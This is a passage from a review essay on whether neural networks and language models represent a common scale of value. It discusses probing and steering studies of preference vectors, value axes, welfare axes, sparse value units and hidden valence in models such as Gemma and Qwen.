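A single learner has advantages in other settings. *CURIOUS* (2018) describes an agent that uses one policy for many goals, which lets it reuse parts of its network for similar goals, although such policies are more prone to forgetting. Dulberg's separate learners could not share parts this way. The researchers also imposed the separation, so Dulberg's results don't show that a network would divide itself by need without being designed to.

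### Shared structure, shared value and a single goal

A network can share structure across tasks without having any scale of value, so this sharing does not show that training on many tasks gives a network one central goal. For example, the ring that Driscoll and colleagues found stores a direction, and it would work equally well whether the response earned food, water or nothing.

Learners with different objectives can still share a scale of value. Dulberg's agents had four learners with four objectives, and adding up their values worked only because they were in comparable units. If the water learner's rewards had all been ten times larger, its values would have been too, and thirst would have dominated nearly every choice. Like Millidge and colleagues' model, these agents need a common scale to choose but not to learn.

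A shared scale is also not the same as a goal held inside the network. Battista's networks had the same reward in every task, so there was no second goal to compare it with. In Yang and Driscoll's networks, the task changed, but an input line specified it. *Flexible Prefrontal Control over Hippocampal Episodic Memory for Goal-Directed Generalization* (Zheng, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent to find either of two hidden targets in a maze. The network had to use the goal, but the researchers supplied it through a single input, either 0 or 1, that indicated which target to look for.

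A better test would train the network to get food and water by navigating mazes, pressing levers and choosing between pictures. The network would have to infer its current goal, for example from how rewarding its recent food and water had been. If it represented that goal in one place, changing one pattern of activity should switch it from food to water in all three tasks, including in mazes it had not been trained on. If it had learned a separate policy for each task, a change that made it seek water in the maze might leave it pressing the lever for food.

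## Value-like representations inside language models

The networks that chose between goods learned from a reward whose scale the researchers had set. A language model's training is less direct. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, then adjust it to give responses that people or automatic graders prefer. Neither stage requires the model to contain a scale of value.

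Researchers who look for such a scale mostly study the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token that every layer of the network reads and adds to. They use linear probes to test whether these numbers encode a variable. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the numbers and see how the output changes, much as others have passed current through a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex.

### Utilities for 6,000 tasks

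In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task to do from each pair they were shown. The 6,000 tasks ranged from competition mathematics and story writing to harmful requests.

The researchers then gave each task a utility that best accounted for the choices. They assumed that a task's appeal varies from one occasion to the next around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, σ. The probability of choosing task A over task B is then

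Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

If the averages are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. So far, we can say only that the model chooses as if it had these values, which it may not represent internally.

Next, the researchers had the models read each task by itself and trained a probe to predict its utility from the residual stream at the end of the user's message. On tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of training entirely, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. The probe's weights define a direction in the residual stream, which the researchers call the preference vector.

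A probe could perform well by detecting only the type of task, not how much the model favors it. To separate the two, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the preferences. When a prompt described the model as adoring or hating cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices (correlation about 0.95). In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. In 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma, the task that matched the interest had the largest score change of the 50 tasks.

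They also gave the models an "evil" persona, a character who enjoys cruelty. Under the default Assistant persona, Gemma's probe scored responses to harmless requests 4.52 points higher than responses to harmful ones. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text-reading model did not show this reversal. In Qwen, the evil persona shrank the gap between harmless and harmful requests but did not reverse it.

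The direction may represent something broader than preference, perhaps what the current character would endorse, with liking a task as one example. It also separated true statements from false ones, and in Gemma the separation reversed when the persona was a compulsive liar. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) had already identified a single direction in another Qwen model that affected judgments of value, sentiment and truth.

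### Changing Gemma's choices

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. Across 150 pairs, Gemma's chance of choosing a given task rose from about 1% with the direction subtracted to about 99% with it added. The largest change was only 6% of the typical size of the activations, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall effect.

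Steering only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, lowering the value of one worked much better than raising it, perhaps because the values of most harmless tasks were already high in Gemma.

Steering worked best in layers 17 to 26 of Gemma's 62. Another experiment suggests that the choice appears slightly later. The researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order, copied the activations from the end of that prompt, and pasted them into the original one. This reversed more than half of the choices in layers 28 to 34, but almost none before layer 25. Gemma may therefore evaluate the tasks first and then store its choice at the end of the prompt, much as Padoa-Schioppa proposed that a monkey's brain uses the values of the juices on offer to choose one. However, part of what the researchers copied was only the chosen task's position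 in the prompt, since about 31% of choices still changed when they pasted the activations into a prompt with two unrelated tasks.

### One scale, several characters

The personas a language model plays may share part of their representation of preferences. Gilg and colleagues compared the Assistant with six other personas in Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's. If the probe trained on the Assistant tracked only the Assistant's preferences, it should have predicted the evil persona's utilities about that badly, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with them. For all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe did better than the similarity of the two personas' preferences would suggest.

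The probes transferred only partially between personas. When neither persona was the Assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona it was tested on and 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. Steering with the Assistant's direction transferred better, moving the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to 95% on average across the other six personas.

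The researchers could also use the direction to steer the evil persona toward helpful tasks, which its prompt describes as disgusting. This counts against the objection that the direction just makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely.

Gemma's personas thus seem to share part of a scale for value but not a set of preferences, so two personas can value the same thing differently. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a fixed set of preferences underlying all the personas and found no clear evidence of one.

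The sharing may not persist after further training. The researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, in addition to prompting it to be one. The original model's probe then correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the original model's utilities. Yet in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the original model beat the similarity baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into it. Larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate, or a sadist may be harder to predict than a character such as a sarcastic assistant.

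### Where the preference vector fails

Steering barely worked in Qwen, even though its utilities were easier to decode than Gemma's. In a small trial with ten pairs of tasks, steering at the best layer produced a change of 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times more strongly didn't help much. Qwen sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering is often weaker in models of this kind. The method may therefore explain the weak effect, but there is no good evidence yet that Qwen uses the direction to choose.

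Even Gemma can choose without the direction. When the researchers removed it from the residual stream at every token, Gemma made the same choice as before on 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Gemma's weights stayed the same, so it could not have learned a new method, and whatever it used instead must already have been there.

The substitutes might be many narrower signals. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from the recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The new probes predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but did badly on topics they had not seen. Gemma could be choosing partly with signals like these, each useful for some topics. Gilg and colleagues also consider that one direction out of 5,376 might be too small a part of the network to matter, but this fits less easily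 with their finding that removing a random direction had a larger effect.

### Is the model on the right track?

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for value in a different sense, the expected success of what the model is already doing. *The Value Axis* used 300 conversations in which a model had to edit paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and received +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the model had worked out the dash rule, its next paragraph was on course to succeed as soon as a dash appeared. The researchers subtracted the average activations before the dash from those after it, did the same for the other rules, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

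In Qwen3-8B, activity along this axis also reflected progress on other tasks. It was higher when the model was confident in its answer to a math problem and when code was correct rather than corrupted. It dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering the model toward high value made these changes less frequent, and steering it toward low value had the opposite effect.

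Training on preferences altered the axis too. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. Training raised how often that word had the highest value on the list from 21%, about chance, to 36%. When asked to use their preferred words as names in computer code, these models wrote fewer explanatory comments, as if they were more confident in the code.

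But raising the value of an option in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable each option is. By contrast, adding the preference vector to the options changed Gemma's choices.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a similar signal by training models in a maze. Each tile held an emoji. A ruler earned a reward, a card file brought a penalty, and a receipt had almost no effect. The researchers chose emoji with no obvious good or bad associations, and got the same results when they swapped them. They extracted one direction from moves that led to rewards and another from moves that led to penalties. The two directions were nearly opposite, as the ends of a single scale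 would be.

The scale worked outside the maze, where it distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. Steering toward the penalty end made models express self-doubt and repeatedly interrupt their reasoning. These effects also appeared in models that were never trained on the maze, so the training seems to have used a direction that already existed. Han and colleagues call this direction a functional welfare axis, meaning that it represents an estimate of how well things are going relative to the system's goals.

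The axis is also related to emotion words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions differed mainly in whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. In Han and colleagues' models, the reward direction fell on the pleasant side of a similar scale and the penalty direction on the unpleasant side, but the axis and this scale overlapped only slightly (a similarity of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match).

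Expecting to succeed at a task is different from wanting to succeed at it. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of formatting a table correctly and a 60% chance of solving a hard puzzle. A signal for expected success should be higher for the table, even if the model would always choose the puzzle. In a discussion of *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models*, a summary of the maze study, Han doubted that the trained models "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, though the team had not tested this rigorously.

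### Silencing the units that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for expected success in individual units of the residual stream. They define value as the chance that a model will reach the correct answer if it continues from its current point. They trained a small network to predict this chance from all the units in a layer, then discarded the units it relied on least. Less than 1% of the units were enough to predict success about as well as all of them had. The researchers call these value neurons. (The other 99% may still carry some of the same information.)

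They also found units, which they call dopamine neurons, that track a prediction error. Here, the error is the change in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. Unlike the dopamine signal in the brain, these units have no known role in training the network.

To test whether the value units matter, the researchers silenced the top 1% of them in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. The table gives the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, which was 75.2% with nothing silenced. Wanda is a standard method for finding the most important parts of a network from the size of its weights and activations.

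| Layer | Value units silenced | Random units silenced | Units chosen by Wanda silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Silencing units that helped predict the next token, a task unrelated to reward, also did no harm. The value units are clearly important for solving these problems, but they might matter for some reason other than value. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They warn that a probe trained on different answers might select different units, and that the value units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations. Losing a few of those could disrupt everything the later layers do.

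The researchers tried to rule out general damage by testing factual recall. Silencing the value units in layer 2 changed accuracy on two sets of factual questions by only 3 to 4 points, while accuracy on three sets of reasoning problems fell by 16 to 40 points. This is some evidence against general damage, but the reasoning problems also require much longer answers. If the damage caused an error that ruins the answer once in every 500 tokens, a five-token answer would avoid it 99% of the time, and a 500-token solution only about 37% of the time. A fairer comparison would use long answers that involve little reasoning, such as reciting a memorized text.

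### Which results support a common currency?

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) assesses several of these studies using Sripada's distinctions between "as if" and causal value, and between value for learning and value for choosing.

Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier. The answers were consistent enough for the researchers to fit utilities to them, and probes could predict those utilities from the activations of twelve models. Williams counts the answers alone as evidence only of an "as if" scale. The probes provide some support for a causal scale, but the researchers didn't use steering to test whether the scale was causal.

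Han and colleagues compare their axis with the common currency that Levy and Glimcher proposed for the brain. Williams finds little evidence that the axis plays this role in either learning or choice. An outside training program used the maze rewards to change the models' weights, and it did not require an internal signal. To compare moves, a model would need a separate value for each available move, and the researchers did not find such values. At most, the axis might help determine whether a model continues or changes course.

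Gilg and colleagues found a value for each option and could change the model's choice by altering that value. Williams considers this the strongest evidence so far for a scale that affects a model's choices as it makes them. But removing the preference vector hardly changed Gemma's choices, so Williams concludes that the vector is at most part of the mechanism.

A common currency also has to record how much better one option is than another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently and almost never made circular choices, but how much they preferred one option to another depended partly on how the options were presented. Moving an option to a different place in the list could change its apparent value, and adding a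 clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

A model also does not necessarily work harder for what it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models do a task better when success brings an outcome they prefer, and reports a gap between their rankings and their behavior. We would expect an animal to put more effort into getting a more valuable reward.

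Overlapping codes can also be a sign that a model conflates different kinds of value. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found that many models represent moral, grammatical and economic value in overlapping ways, and that a sentence's morality distorted their ratings of grammaticality and economic value. A common currency should let a model weigh a moral harm against a price without making an immoral sentence seem less grammatical.

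### Choices that depend on a hidden past

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), the newest of these studies, provides evidence of a kind that Williams found missing. The researchers had unsteered models describe their experience of two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Each model then reread the same text while the researchers steered it toward a pleasant or unpleasant state during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it would rather continue in.

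The text was identical in all conditions, so the steering could affect the choice only through stored results of the model's earlier computations. The more pleasant the steering in a zone had been, the more the model favored that zone. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects, centered near zero. This resembles a common currency for learning, at least within one conversation, because a signal during an experience changed a later choice.

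The effect was clear in five of seven models. Gemma-3-27B was one of the exceptions, although Gilg and colleagues had steered its choices almost completely. The results might differ because Berg and Kaiser used a different direction and added it at layer 31, after the layers where the preference vector worked best.

The models' choices also seem to reflect stored information that a place is good, rather than a memory of having felt good there. The effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and it changed the models' predictions of what a third person would choose just as much.

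Berg and Kaiser tracked the effect through training in one family of models. It was nearly absent after the model had learned only to predict text, and emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses. Han and colleagues found their axis even in models trained only to predict text, so a scale from good to bad may form first, and later training may connect it to choices.

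### The four tests

The table applies the four tests for a centralized objective to these findings.

| Representation | Readable? | Shared across contexts? | Causally used? | The only one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | Yes, in Gemma and Qwen | Across topics; partly across personas | Steering changes choices in Gemma, but hardly in Qwen | No: choices survive its removal |
| Value axis | Yes | Across guessing games, mathematics and code | For confidence and changing course, not for choosing options | Not tested |
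| Functional welfare axis | Yes | Across the maze, mathematics and general knowledge | For confidence and self-doubt; no evidence for choosing moves | Not tested |
| Sparse value units | Yes, from under 1% of units | Partly: the selected units overlap between sets of problems | Silencing them ruins mathematics, perhaps through general damage | Unclear: nothing made up for the loss, but it may not have been a loss of value |
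| Hidden valence | Not tested separately | The same for oneself and others | Yes, in five of seven models | Not tested |

Most of the causal evidence comes from steering. Like stimulating a brain, steering can show that a representation is able to influence choices, but not that the model normally relies on it. To find out what Gemma normally relies on, researchers could remove the preference vector, then also remove the narrower directions that predict its choices, one by one, until the choices change.
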